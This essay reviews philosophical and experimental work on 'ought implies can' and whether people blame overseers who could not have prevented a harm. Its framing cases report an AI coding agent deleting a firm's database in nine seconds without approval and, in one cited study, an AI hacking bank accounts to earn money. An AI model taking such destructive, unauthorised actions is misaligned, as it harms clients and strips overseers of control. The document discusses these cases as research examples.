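# Whether people blame overseers who could not have prevented a harm

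## Obligation, blame and the limits of an overseer

An overseer is a person whose role is to watch the conduct of others, human or machine, and to step in before harm results. Examples include lifeguards and employees who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on live computer systems with little prompting. Sometimes an overseer fails when nobody in that position could have succeeded. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can have a duty she is unable to meet; Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, trace the debate back to Cicero and Kant. Psychologists run experiments on a separate question, whether other people blame her for failing.

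Suppose a firm sells booking software and runs a dozen AI agents to maintain it, with one employee watching them all. While she is reading one agent's output, another hits an access error on a routine job and deletes a client's records in nine seconds. She has a stop button on her screen and the training and permission to press it, but she doesn't learn of the deletion until the client calls.

The nine seconds come from a real incident, which Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Nobody had approved the deletion. The founder, Jer Crane, announced two days later that the data had been restored. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane blamed Cursor and, more harshly, the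 cloud provider Railway, whose interface let the agent delete a storage volume without a confirmation step. Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied. He also said he had not known that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. His critics were talking about what he should have done, his reply was about who caused the deletion, and his remark about the backups was about what he knew, so settling one of these points doesn't settle the others.

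### Cause, duty, capacity and blame

One can ask four questions about the employee with the dozen agents: whether she caused the loss, whether she should have stopped it, whether she could have stopped it, and whether she is to blame.

In everyday English, the single word "responsible" can mean all four. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a reckless and incompetent ship's captain. In the story, as retold by Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), a philosophy blog, "responsibility" refers at different points to the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties and his liability. Vincent (2011), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, separated six such meanings and argued that many disputes about responsibility arise from confusing them. Moral psychologists have mostly stopped asking participants about responsibility because of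 this ambiguity, according to Malle (2021) in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field.

Cause is hard to apply here, even though it looks like the most factual of the four. The employee didn't delete anything. She only failed to stop the deletion, and so did the accountant down the corridor. If we count her failure as a cause and ignore his, we do so because watching the agents was her job. This fits Vincent's scheme as Philosophical Disquisitions sets it out, in which most outcomes have many causes and only a duty, usually one that comes with a role, justifies singling out one person's part.

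The duty existed before anything went wrong. Malle calls judgements about what people are required to do norm judgements. People typically make them about future actions, to teach, warn or persuade, and treat an action as either required or not. Blame comes afterwards, is directed at a person, and has degrees. In Malle's account, people judging an unintended harm ask whether the person should have prevented it and whether she could have. The second question is about her capacity to prevent that particular harm, which is narrower than the general powers of reasoning and choice that Vincent calls capacity-responsibility. The employee plainly has those general powers.

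Blame also differs from owing compensation. The firm may have to pay the client for the lost records even if nobody who worked there deserves criticism.

### Two principles about ability

The philosophical dispute turns on two conditional claims.

- **Ought implies can:** if a person ought to do something, then she can do it.
- **Blame implies can:** if a person is to blame for not doing something, then she could have done it.

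Both principles also work in reverse. If a person cannot do something, the principle about duty implies that she has no obligation to do it, and the principle about blame implies that she is not to blame for leaving it undone. If we assume that the employee could not have stopped the deletion, four verdicts on her are possible, and they bear on the principles differently.

| Did she have a duty to stop it? | Is she to blame? | Ought implies can | Blame implies can |
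|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | False | Holds |
| Yes | Yes | False | False |
| No | No | Holds | Holds |
| No | Yes | Holds | False |

Someone can consistently reject "ought implies can" and keep "blame implies can" by saying that an overseer had a duty to prevent a harm, was unable to do so, and is blameless. Buckwalter, in *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, calls such cases "blameless transgression". Blame without any duty is hard to make sense of, and the usual argument from "ought implies can" to "blame implies can" relies on this: if blame requires a duty, and a duty requires ability, then blame requires ability. Someone who rejects "ought implies can" cannot use this argument, but can still hold that inability excuses people directly.

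Buckwalter asks why people plead inability. When the employee says "I couldn't have stopped it", she may mean that she had no duty to stop it, in which case there is nothing to excuse. Or she may be admitting the duty and asking not to be blamed.

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends the principle about duty in detail. He argues that an obligation to do something brings with it a reason to do it, and that a reason for action is always a reason for something the person could potentially do. He defines what she could potentially do as what she has both the ability and the opportunity to do. He grants that the claim about reasons for action is the most likely to be disputed. He also holds that people have obligations at particular times. On his view, the employee had a duty in the morning to keep watch, but she had no duty to stop the deletion once she could no longer stop it.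 Immediately afterwards she acquired new duties, such as telling the client.

Vranas's best example is a rare book that you promised to return to a friend by nine o'clock but lost abroad. At half past eight you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit your friend just as well. You clearly ought to buy it. If you still had a duty to return the original, you would owe your friend both copies. You don't, so that duty must have already lapsed. The argument works well when a substitute is available, but the employee had none to offer during the nine seconds of the deletion, so the example is less persuasive there. Vranas himself claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to his opponents.

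Those opponents can point to duties that come with roles. The philosopher Richard Feldman observed that incompetent teachers ought to explain things clearly even when they are unable to. An overseer's duty looks like one of these. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, tries to accommodate both sides by arguing that the meaning of "ought" changes with the purpose of the conversation. "She ought to have caught it" may describe how things ideally go, and then it can be true even though she had no chance. Telling her during the nine seconds that she ought to catch it would be pointless advice if she couldn't, so in that sense "ought" does imply "can". An accusation also requires that she was able to catch it, unless she was herself at fault for being unable.

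If Bradley is right, some of the disagreement is about what "ought" means. This is still a problem for surveys that use the word, because researchers can't be sure which of these senses the participants understood.

### What kind of inability, and who can see it

"Could not" covers several situations. The employee might have been physically unable to act because she had fainted or lost her network connection. She might have seen the deletion begin and frozen in panic. She might not have known that anything was happening, or she might have known but had too little time. Or she might have had the knowledge and the time but no authority, because the firm's rules allowed her to report an agent but only someone else to halt it.

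Philosophers disagree about which of these count. Vranas defines ability as including skill, physical capacity and knowledge, while opportunity depends on the situation. He excludes psychological obstacles, so someone who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still able to do it in his sense. On that definition, paralysis cancels a duty but panic does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that many writers treat knowledge as a separate condition from control, though some treat it as part of control. Lack of authority is perhaps the most debatable case. An employee without permission to halt an agent could still pull out a cable, and some observers will call her unable to stop it while others will call her obedient. According to the summary by Philosophical Disquisitions, Vincent holds that deciding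 which incapacities excuse someone is partly a matter of setting standards, so the facts about the person do not settle it alone.

The distinction between general and specific ability also matters a great deal for overseers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve now. Similarly, the employee could stop deletions in general but not this one. An outsider who hears "she was trained and she had a stop button" learns only that she had the general ability. Her button was a nominal override, a control that existed on the panel but that she could not have used in time.

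Observers can see some inabilities, but others have to be explained, and observers may not believe the explanation. Buckwalter and Turri told participants about Walter, who has promised to collect Brown from the airport and then cannot. In one version, Walter has had a serious car accident and is physically unable to go. In the other, he has clinical depression and is psychologically unable to go. Every participant agreed that Walter was literally unable to pick Brown up in the accident version, but 32% agreed in the depression version, although the story stated plainly that he was unable to go. In a second story, a playground safety worker sees broken glass where children play barefoot. At least 95% of participants agreed that he was unable to pick it up when his legs were suddenly paralyzed. When he had a panic attack instead, between 51% and 71% agreed, depending on how the researchers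 had worded an earlier question.

Buckwalter and Turri suspect that stigma about mental illness causes the gap, in which case the gap may not extend to an overloaded employee. But her inability also needs explaining, because an outsider sees a healthy person at a desk with a working screen. To understand why she could not act, he has to reconstruct what she was reading, how many other agents were waiting and how long the deletion took. Malle, who is generally optimistic about how carefully people assign blame, concedes that they have considerable leeway in judging what someone could have done or known.

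### Whose judgement counts, and how researchers measure it

After a failure, a jury may have to decide whether the overseer was negligent, her employer decides whether to keep her, and a regulator may investigate. The employer and the regulator also hear what the public thinks. Experts and written standards shape some of these decisions, but the people who make them are rarely philosophers, and they bring ordinary ideas of fault with them. Legal theory draws on the same ideas. Hart's account of negligence, as Greenberg describes it in *What Does It Say About Me?*, starts from the common idea that responsibility requires the capacity to have done otherwise. Malle reviews experiments in which participants recommended sanctions such as fines, jail, suspension or demotion, and concludes that blame helps produce these recommendations rather than merely accompanying them.

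Researchers mostly study such judgements with short written stories, and the experiment about Walter is typical. Buckwalter and Turri recruited 80 United States residents through an online labour market, paid each 30 cents for about two minutes, and randomly assigned them to the accident or the depression version. Each participant chose one of four statements: Walter is obligated and able, obligated but unable, not obligated but able, or not obligated and unable. On the next screen, participants answered the yes-or-no question about whether he was literally unable, which checked that they accepted the premise. Last, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Walter deserved blame.

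If participants are asked only about obligation, those who want to excuse Walter may deny that he had one because they have no other way to excuse him. The forced choice is meant to reduce that pressure by having them judge duty and ability together. But the answer options matter too. Buckwalter reports that Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa got a different majority answer when they asked the question differently, which bears directly on whether a duty survives the inability to meet it. Malle warns more generally that participants will reinterpret a question that does not fit the story, without saying so.

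Random assignment allows a causal conclusion. If two groups differ only in the story they read, and their average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, then the change in the story shifted the average, but it may not have changed everyone's rating. An average of 4 on a 7-point scale can come from a group of undecided people, or from one in which half chose 1 and half chose 7.

In real data, participants are often divided. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read the same story about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which the system does by hacking bank accounts. They rated how much each party was to blame on 100-point scales. The average was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. The standard deviation, which measures spread, was 35 points for the user, compared with about 29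 if answers were scattered evenly along the whole scale, so the average of 45 does not describe a typical participant's view. If the differences between each participant's two ratings followed a bell curve, the effect size suggests that roughly one participant in four blamed the user at least as much as the AI.

Averages are also a poor test of "blame implies can" because the principle rules out all blame for someone who could not act. If average blame falls from 5 to 2 when a story makes the person unable to act, inability clearly matters to participants. But on a scale that starts at 1, an average of 2 means that some participants gave more than the lowest rating, and a few may have blamed the person outright. To find out whether participants hold the principle, a researcher has to check whether individuals who accepted the inability still blamed the person.

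Most participants in this research have been English speakers in the United States, and Buckwalter cites work by Pascale Willemsen in which English speakers were more willing to blame than German speakers. For overseers, a bigger limitation may be that the stories present inability as a fact. Readers are told that Walter is not able to get to the airport, whereas an employee at a disciplinary hearing has to use logs and timings to show that they could not have acted, before people who already know the outcome.

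## Whether a duty survives the inability to meet it

Buckwalter and Turri report that 80% of people who read about Walter's car accident chose the statement that he was obligated to pick up Brown but physically unable to, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing among the four statements. Among people who read that Walter had depression, 88% chose the matching answer. Only 13 of them accepted that depression made him literally unable to go, but 12 of those 13 still called him obligated, so doubts about his inability don't explain the result.

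Taken literally, these answers contradict "ought implies can", and Buckwalter and Turri concluded that commonsense morality rejects the principle. Their critics repeated the experiment and found nearly the same percentage, so the dispute is about what participants meant.

### Obligated but unable

Buckwalter and Turri changed both the story and the wording in their second experiment. Participants judged either what Michael, the playground safety worker, "ought" to do about the broken glass or what he had a "duty" to do. Large majorities said he had the duty but was unable to meet it, whichever word they read. Buckwalter and Turri reused the airport story in the third experiment, but put half the participants in Walter's place with a version that began "You promised". Of these participants, 89% said they had the duty, compared with 76% of those who judged Walter.

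Promises and jobs create duties in advance, so participants might have been thinking of a duty that Walter or Michael had before anything went wrong. The fifth experiment therefore used a story with no promise or job. Michael is in a secluded park when a small girl falls into a pond, and he cannot save her because his legs are paralyzed. Some participants read that the paralysis had just struck him, while others read that he had had it since birth, so he could never have saved her. In the sixth experiment, either Michael cannot swim fast enough to reach her or no human could. That last version is closest to the case of an overseer whose task is beyond anyone, and 95% of those who read it said that Michael ought to save the girl but was unable to. A story about a lifeguard gave a similar result.

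For each version, the table gives the percentage who chose this answer and the average agreement that the man deserved blame, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

| Story and wording | Why he could not act | Had the duty but was unable | Mean blame (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Car accident | 80% | 1.95 |
| Airport | Depression | 88% | 4.49 |
| Playground, "ought" | Paralysed legs | 98% | 2.18 |
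| Playground, "ought" | Panic attack | 89% | 4.11 |
| Playground, "duty" | Paralysed legs | 88% | 2.32 |
| Playground, "duty" | Panic attack | 95% | 4.10 |
| Airport again, about Walter | Car accident | 78% | 1.59 |
| Airport again, about Walter | Depression | 73% | 3.78 |
| Airport again, about "you" | Car accident | 91% | 2.43 |
| Airport again, about "you" | Depression | 88% | 4.23 |
| Pond | Sudden paralysis | 88% | 2.05 |
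| Pond | Paralysis since birth | 95% | 1.38 |
| Pond | He could not swim fast enough | 90% | 2.20 |
| Pond | No human could swim fast enough | 95% | 1.78 |
| Pond, "morally obligated" | Sudden paralysis | 78% | 2.03 |

The majorities are smaller among people who accepted a psychological inability. In the third experiment, 38 participants agreed that depression had left Walter, or themselves, literally unable to go. Of those judging Walter, 62% chose "obligated but unable", as did 77% of those judging themselves. Both figures are well above chance but well below the 92% in the first experiment, and the groups are so small that these percentages could be quite inaccurate.

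Participants might also have agreed to any obligation suggested to them. To check this, Buckwalter and Turri asked some people in the seventh experiment whether Michael was morally obligated to save the girl, and others whether he was legally obligated to. When he was paralysed, 78% of the first group said that he was obligated but unable, while 74% of the second group said that he was neither obligated nor able. So people did distinguish between the two kinds of obligation. Buckwalter and Turri also suggest that inability cancels legal duties but not moral ones, which might explain the mixed public reaction to insanity verdicts. Their data support this only weakly, because even when Michael could swim and was able to save the girl, 61% said that he had no legal duty to. For most participants, then, there was no legal duty for paralysis to cancel. An overseer usually does have a duty under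 a contract, and the experiment does not show whether people think that inability ends it.

### A wish or a duty

The sentence "little children ought to not suffer" expresses a wish about the world without assigning a duty to anyone in particular. If participants understood "ought" in this way, their answers have no bearing on the principle, which is about what a person has a duty to do.

This objection arose over a different set of stories. Mizrahi (2015), in *Ought, Can, and Presupposition*, had 93 people read about a student or a professor who misses an appointment because of forgetting it or getting locked in a room. On average, they agreed more strongly that the person ought to keep the appointment than that the person could. Kurthy and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *A brief note on the ambiguity of ‘ought’*, replied that "ought" has several senses, that only some of them matter to the principle,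 and that Mizrahi had not told participants which sense to use.

In a response also titled *Ought, Can, and Presupposition*, Mizrahi described a second study with 123 participants and tighter wording. In it, Professor Smith has promised to meet a student, Sid, but gets locked in his classroom. Each participant rated one of three statements from 1 to 5, all of which began "Taking into consideration all the facts about this case". The statement that Smith can keep his promise averaged 2.03, the statement that he ought to averaged 3.64, and the statement that he is to blame for failing to averaged 2.6. The new wording makes the wishful sense of "ought" less likely. But each participant rated only one statement, so the averages can't show that anyone thought both that Smith ought to keep his promise and that he couldn't. Some participants may also have thought that he could still make it up to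 Sid later. Mizrahi concludes only that the principle may be true but philosophers can't treat it as too obvious to need an argument.

This objection is weaker against Buckwalter and Turri because they also used the words "obligated" and "duty", which people don't normally use to express wishes, and got much the same percentages.

Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, argue against defending the principle as a claim about a more refined concept than the everyday one. They say that philosophers who endorse it rarely describe such a concept, and usually present themselves as talking about the ordinary one. A theory built on a special sense of "ought" would also have little to offer people arguing about what someone ordinarily ought to do. That seems right for overseers, at least, because a manager or juror who says that the employee ought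 to have stopped the deletion is using the everyday word.

### Whether people meant "still obligated"

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, offered a more damaging explanation. Walter makes a promise and then has an accident, and "obligated, but not able" summarises those events in order. Each of the other three options leaves something out. The instruction to choose the option that "best applies" also sounds like part of a reading test. A participant could therefore pick this answer to show she had followed the story, without believing Walter was still obligated after the crash.

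The researchers gave 123 people Walter's story with one of three sets of options. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". With the two halves swapped, to read "not able, but obligated", 47.5% chose it. With "even if" and "because" in place of "but" and "and", only 5% said that Walter was obligated even if he was unable, and 88% said that he was not obligated because he was unable. The difference of 40 percentage points from reordering two clauses suggests that people did not have a settled view that Walter's duty continued.

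In a second study, Kurthy and colleagues presented the original four options, then asked the people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after he became unable to go. Of the 31 who also accepted that he was literally unable, 23 said no. One explained, "He WAS obligated, but cannot physically do it". The other eight did mean it, so a minority did reject the principle.

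Turri (2017), in *How “Ought” Exceeds but Implies “Can”*, called the timing objection ad hoc and pointed to the man with lifelong paralysis, who could never have saved the girl and so cannot have had a duty that lapsed along with his ability. This example helps less than it seems to, because that version also mentions the drowning girl before the paralysis, so someone who only wanted to summarise the story would choose the same option. However, Kurthy and colleagues tested their own wording only on the sudden paralysis, so their data don't show how people would have judged the lifelong one.

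Turri had a better answer in an experiment where participants marked a timeline instead of choosing between sentences. Alex has promised to deliver a signed document by 4 p.m., and he has to start driving by 3 to get there in time. Participants dragged a bar along a timeline from 1 to 5 p.m. to show how long each of several statements stayed true. On average, they judged that Alex's ability to deliver the document on time ended at about 3:16, and his responsibility to do so at about 4:09. They judged that it stopped being worth encouraging him to go at about 3:17, almost exactly when his ability ended. In another version, Alex could send the document by email until 4 p.m., and all three bars ended close to 4.

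This is probably the strongest evidence that people think a duty can outlast the ability to meet it, because participants marked the times themselves. But they marked the responsibility as ending around the deadline. Some may have read "a responsibility to deliver the document by 4 pm" as an assignment that runs until 4 p.m., and drawn the bar to match, without considering whether Alex was still obliged to do anything at 3:30. Similarly, the employee who watches a dozen agents had a duty throughout the nine seconds of the deletion in the sense that her job description didn't change.

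Turri thinks that people use "ought" both to describe a responsibility and to encourage someone to act on it. In another of the experiments, Alex's sister Julia tells him that he ought to deliver a package by 4 p.m., and adds either that he can only just make it or that it is no longer possible. On a 7-point scale, people agreed about equally in both cases that she was describing a moral obligation (4.88 when it was possible, 5.08 when it was not). They agreed less that she was encouraging him when it was impossible (4.33) than when it was possible (5.83). These results fit Bradley's suggestion that "ought" implies "can" in advice but may not in a description of how things ideally go.

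Turri also varied the tense and the listener. When Julia told Alex that he ought to have delivered the package yesterday, participants took her to be blaming him, with an average rating of about 5.7. When she said it about him to someone else, some thought she was blaming him and others thought she wasn't. So a manager who tells the employee "you ought to have caught it" will probably sound as if he is blaming her, even if he only means to state what her job was.

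### A different question, and a different bias

After criticising the old question, Kurthy and colleagues wrote a new one. They first checked that participants accepted that the person was unable to act, and corrected the few who didn't. They then told participants that there was no correct answer and asked for their opinion. Participants chose between saying that the person was still obligated under these circumstances, even if he was unable, and saying that he was not obligated because he was unable.

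The results reversed. When Walter was in hospital after his accident, 126 of 127 participants said he was not obligated to collect Brown, whether the question used "obligated", "duty" or "ought". The playground worker's whole body was now paralysed, and 86% said he was not obligated to remove the glass. For the man at the pond, 73% said he was not obligated, and the figure for a rewritten lifeguard story fell between those two.

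The words "because he is unable to do so" might have led participants to answer "not obligated" by supplying a reason for it. Kurthy and colleagues tested this in the playground story by removing the mention of inability from both statements for half of the participants. The share who answered "not obligated" was 84% without those words and 88% with them, which is no real difference.

The participants' written explanations are at least as informative as the percentages. The one participant who held the hospitalised Walter to his obligation wrote that he should send notice and appoint a proxy. This is a new duty, which Walter might be able to meet. It is much like the duty that the employee would have, on Vranas's theory, to tell the client after the deletion. Others thought that the playground worker should at least shout a warning, although in the story he couldn't speak. About half of those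 who held the man at the pond to his duty had mistaken his paralysis for fear. One of them wrote, "He needs to overcome his fear and save the girl".

Several people defended the playground worker's obligation by citing his position, with answers such as "That's his job." Kurthy and colleagues accept that these participants may really reject the principle. They also suggest that the participants may have meant that a role normally brings certain obligations, and that a person keeps the role even while one of those obligations is suspended. This is the most important point in the exchange for overseers, because on that reading people can agree that it was the employee's duty to stop deletions without saying that she was obligated to stop this one.

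The new question also has a weakness. It came before the question about blame, so participants who wanted to excuse Walter may have done so by denying his obligation, a tendency psychologists call excuse validation. Buckwalter and Turri suspect that excuse validation is why "ought implies can" has appealed to so many philosophers, and Kurthy and colleagues concede that it may have affected their participants.

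Henne and colleagues make a related point about Brit, who has promised to meet Dan for a beer and has a car accident on the way. They say most people would withdraw the claim that she ought to meet him. But the accident makes her blameless as well as unable to meet him, and people may be responding to her blamelessness. They rely on an experiment by Chituc and colleagues, in which most participants said that a man who deliberately made himself late still ought to arrive on time, but most denied this of a man whose car had broken down.

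The two teams who reject the principle disagree about cases where someone is unable to meet a duty through no fault of their own. Buckwalter and Turri found that most people think Walter still has his duty after a car accident, while Henne and colleagues expect people to say he no longer has it. An overseer who, through no fault of her own, could not have prevented a harm is in Walter's position.

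Part of the disagreement is about what "implies" means in "ought implies can". Henne and colleagues argue against the claim that the principle is true by definition, as it is true by definition that bachelors are male. If it were, competent speakers would deny "ought" whenever they denied "can", so a solid group of exceptions is enough to refute it. They don't think confusion explains the exceptions, because Chituc and colleagues got the same results after removing participants who had misjudged the man's ability. Kurthy and colleagues can accept all this and still say that inability normally cancels an obligation, except when people cause their own inability. What normally happens matters more than the definition for predicting how people will judge an overseer.

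The wider literature is just as divided. *Recent experimental work on “ought” implies “can”* (2019), a review, presents evidence that "ought" neither entails nor presupposes "can". In *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, Cohen (2017) supports explanations of the experimental results under which the principle is both intuitive and true. Derek Leben (2018) also defends the principle in the chapter *In Defense of ‘Ought Implies Can’*.

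### Listening to participants, and changing the verb

In *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) describes a study that Kyle Thompson did as his doctoral student. Participants thought aloud as they filled in the survey, and Thompson interviewed them afterwards. In the main story, a man has agreed to meet a friend at the cinema at six. He decides he doesn't want to go, and waits at home until it is too late to get there. Participants' ratings matched those of the original experiment. They tended to agree that at ten to six he ought to make it to the cinema by six, and almost all denied that he could.

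When they spoke aloud, however, some explained that he ought to *try* to get there. Others said that he should have left earlier, when he still could have made it. By Thompson's count, almost 90% of participants interpreted the questions in ways that fit "ought implies can".

The man in this story caused his own inability, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about Walter. But people made the same substitutions in the written answers that Kurthy and colleagues collected about blameless people, so the problem is probably general. In the comments under Schwitzgebel's post, Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued that the interviews undermine only studies that infer a principle from two separate ratings. An experiment that changes one feature of a story and compares two groups does not depend on that inference. Turri, also in the comments, asked how many of the separate lines of evidence against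 the principle the interviews undermine.

"Must" may be a better word to test than "ought". The two words differ in meaning. A restaurant's bathroom sign might say that customers ought to wash their hands and employees must. Kürthy, Del Prete and Barlassina (2022), in *“Must” implies “can”*, argue that "must" implies "can" but take no position on "ought". They start from a standard theory in linguistics, by Angelika Kratzer. On this theory, "Adam must go" is true if Adam goes in all the best of the outcomes that his circumstances leave open, and "Adam can go" is true if he goes in at least one open outcome. At least one outcome is always open, because the actual one is. So if Adam must go, there is an open outcome in which he goes, and therefore he can go.

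Their experiments test whether English speakers talk as the theory predicts. In the story, Adam, a skilled mountaineer, promises to join a rescue expedition and then breaks his legs. To describe his situation before the injury, 73% of participants preferred "Adam must go" to "Adam is supposed to go". To describe it afterward, 82% of another group preferred "Adam was supposed to go, but he cannot" to "Adam must go, but he cannot". These choices did not depend on whether Adam had fallen down the stairs or broken his own legs to get out of going, though people blamed him far more in the second case.

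Kürthy and colleagues showed a new group the "must" sentence on its own, and 90% accepted it as a correct description. Of those who accepted it, 84% chose the "was supposed to" version when asked what they had in mind. Without the second question, the study would have seemed to show that 90% of people reject the principle.

Workplace rules for overseers are usually written with "must". If these results carry over, few people would say that, during the nine seconds, the employee must stop the deletion but cannot. They would say that she was supposed to stop it. Speakers of other languages might answer differently, because the results depend heavily on small differences in meaning between English verbs.

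### Blame

The two sides disagree much less about blame. When the inability was physical, the average blame ratings in the table are between 1.38 and 2.43, although most of the same participants said the man had a duty. When Michael could have saved the girl and she drowned, average agreement that he deserved blame was 4.05 among people asked about his moral obligation and 4.59 among those asked about his legal one.

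In their eighth experiment, Buckwalter and Turri gave 79 people the story of Walter's accident. One group chose among the usual four statements about obligation and ability, and 85% answered "obligated but unable". The other group chose among four statements in which "blameworthy" replaced "obligated", and 97% answered that Walter was neither blameworthy nor able to go. Everyone in both groups accepted that he was literally unable to go.

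This was the first direct evidence that ordinary people accept "blame implies can", and Buckwalter and Turri called it an initial test. Only about forty people answered the blame question, so the true figure could be under 90%. The contrast between the two groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. Walter's story contains a promise, so participants summarising it will mention an obligation, but nothing in it would lead them to mention blame.

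Ratings on a scale are less clear-cut than the 97%. Kurthy and colleagues asked how much Walter was to blame, from 1 ("no blame") to 7 ("full blame"). The average was only 1.47, but 35 of the 127 participants, more than a quarter, chose a number above 1. Even a 2 on this scale is a small amount of blame, whereas on Buckwalter and Turri's scale a 2 still means disagreeing that Walter deserves blame. These participants blamed a man in hospital at least a little, though almost everyone in the study considered him unable to keep his promise. Some may have wondered whether he had caused the accident, which the story doesn't rule out. Either way, not everyone's judgments fit a strict version of "blame implies can".

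Depression and panic attacks drew much more blame than physical inability, with averages of about 4 compared with about 2. Much of that blame may have come from people who doubted the inability. Most of the people whose ratings averaged 4.49 did not accept that depression left Walter literally unable to go, so their blaming him is consistent with "blame implies can". Buckwalter and Turri reported separate answers about duty for those who accepted the inability, but no separate blame ratings.

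Their figures for the playground still show that disbelief in Michael's inability can't be the whole explanation. In the version with the word "duty", 71% accepted that the panic attack made him literally unable to pick up the glass, and average blame was 4.10. Even if the other 29% all gave him the maximum rating of 7, the people who accepted his inability must have averaged about 2.9. Average blame for paralysis in the same version was 2.32. So it seems that some people believed that Michael couldn't act and blamed him anyway, perhaps because they thought he should have controlled his panic. The groups had about forty people each, so this is only a hint.

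The studies also disagree about whether duty and blame go together. Buckwalter and Turri argue that their averages refute the old idea that having an obligation means being open to criticism for not meeting it. But Kurthy and colleagues looked at individuals, and found that those who said the playground worker was still obligated gave him an average blame rating of 3.67, against 1.49 among those who said he was not. For the man at the pond, the averages were 4.91 and 1.93. They conclude that inability reduces blame by removing the obligation. Their participants' explanations suggest a simpler account, that at least some of these people both held the man to his duty and blamed him because they thought he was only frightened.

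The evidence that people excuse inability is strongest for car accidents and paralysis, which are easy to accept as real. The employee with a dozen agents could not act because she did not know about the deletion in time, and people may be stricter about that kind of inability. *Inability and Obligation in Intellectual Evaluation* (2018) reports four experiments in which participants attributed responsibilities to believe things, even when the person was unable to believe them. Participants sometimes held people responsible for failing to form a true belief when the evidence was good, regardless of the stakes.

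## How judgements of capacity feed into blame

In the pond story, people agreed much less that Michael deserved blame when he was paralysed than when he could have saved the girl. Ratings like these show that inability lowers blame, but not how observers get from a bad event to a verdict, or when they consider what the person was able to do. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out one of the two main explanations, the Path Model of Blame. In this model, observers work through a series of questions, and they ask about capacity only if they think the harm was unintended.

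### The steps of the model

1. The observer notices an event that violates a norm, such as the loss of a client's records.
2. He asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, he may feel angry or sad, but he has nobody to blame.
3. He asks whether the person caused it intentionally.
4. If she did, he considers her reasons. He blames her very little if they justify what she did, and most if they don't.
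5. If she did not, he asks whether she should have prevented the event, which is a question about obligation, and whether she could have, which is a question about capacity.

The fourth step applies to deliberate acts. People judge someone more severely when her reasons seem selfish or vengeful, according to Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2006) and other work cited in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, an earlier chapter on the same theory by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe. Few overseers let a harm happen on purpose, so most cases like that of the employee with a dozen AI agents depend on the fifth step.

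According to Malle and colleagues, people blame someone for an unintended harm only when they believe or assume that she had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it. An observer who never asks whether the employee could have stopped the deletion can still blame her, because he may assume that she could have.

In their earlier chapter, Malle and colleagues divide capacity into the cognitive capacity to foresee the harm and the physical capacity to avert it, and say that a person needs both. Some limits on capacity are lasting, such as a lack of strength. Others are local, and the chapter's example is events that unfold too quickly, which describes the employee's nine seconds well. Lack of authority doesn't fit easily under either heading. Capacity also comes in degrees, because someone may foresee part of a harm, or be able to take some precautions but not the best ones. The chapter's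 flow chart has a "low blame" ending as well as a "no blame" ending, which may allow for the small amounts of blame that some participants gave Walter when he was in hospital.

Malle and colleagues expect people to judge whether someone had an obligation to prevent a harm before judging whether they had the capacity to, because obligation usually takes less information to judge. A job title often shows what someone was supposed to do, whereas their capacity depends on their knowledge, skills, tools and opportunities, and there is no point in investigating these if they had no duty. The order can vary because knowing about a risk can create a duty to guard against it, so a fact about capacity sometimes changes whether people think someone had an obligation.

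The model works whether or not "ought implies can" is true. An observer who decides that the employee lacked the capacity shouldn't blame her, whatever he thinks about her duty. We therefore can't tell from a low blame rating whether he thinks she still had the duty.

### How an omission counts as a cause

The employee deleted nothing, but the observer need not stop at the second step, since Malle and colleagues argue that people accept omissions as causes. In a similar case they discuss, a man lets his pit bull roam around a park and it bites a child. People can see his omission as a cause because the child would not have been bitten if he had put the dog on a leash. Malle and colleagues explain blame for parents and company managers in the same way. In the 2014 version, they say that even a modest causal contribution is enough for the observer to move on to the question of intention.

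But many omissions pass this test, including the accountant's failure to stop the deletion, so an observer still needs to know whose job it was to stop it. Malle and colleagues suggest that someone who hears about a dog bite will quickly look for the owner, who may have helped cause the bite and had an obligation to prevent it. So observers probably use an overseer's role to help judge causation before they consider obligation.

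### Whether people ask in this order

Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, tested the sequence in three studies by observing which information people sought before they judged. The first study restricted participants to particular kinds of information, and the second let them seek whatever they liked. In both, participants were most likely, and fastest, to seek information in the predicted order: causes, then intention, then either reasons or preventability. Participants in the third study followed the same order under time pressure.

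The 2014 article describes the two methods in more detail. In one, participants read about a bad event and could ask any question that would help them decide who or what was to blame, and the researchers categorized the questions. In the other, the researchers offered particular kinds of information in varying order, and participants accepted or refused each offer. Malle and colleagues report that the pattern held even when participants had only two seconds to respond to an offer.

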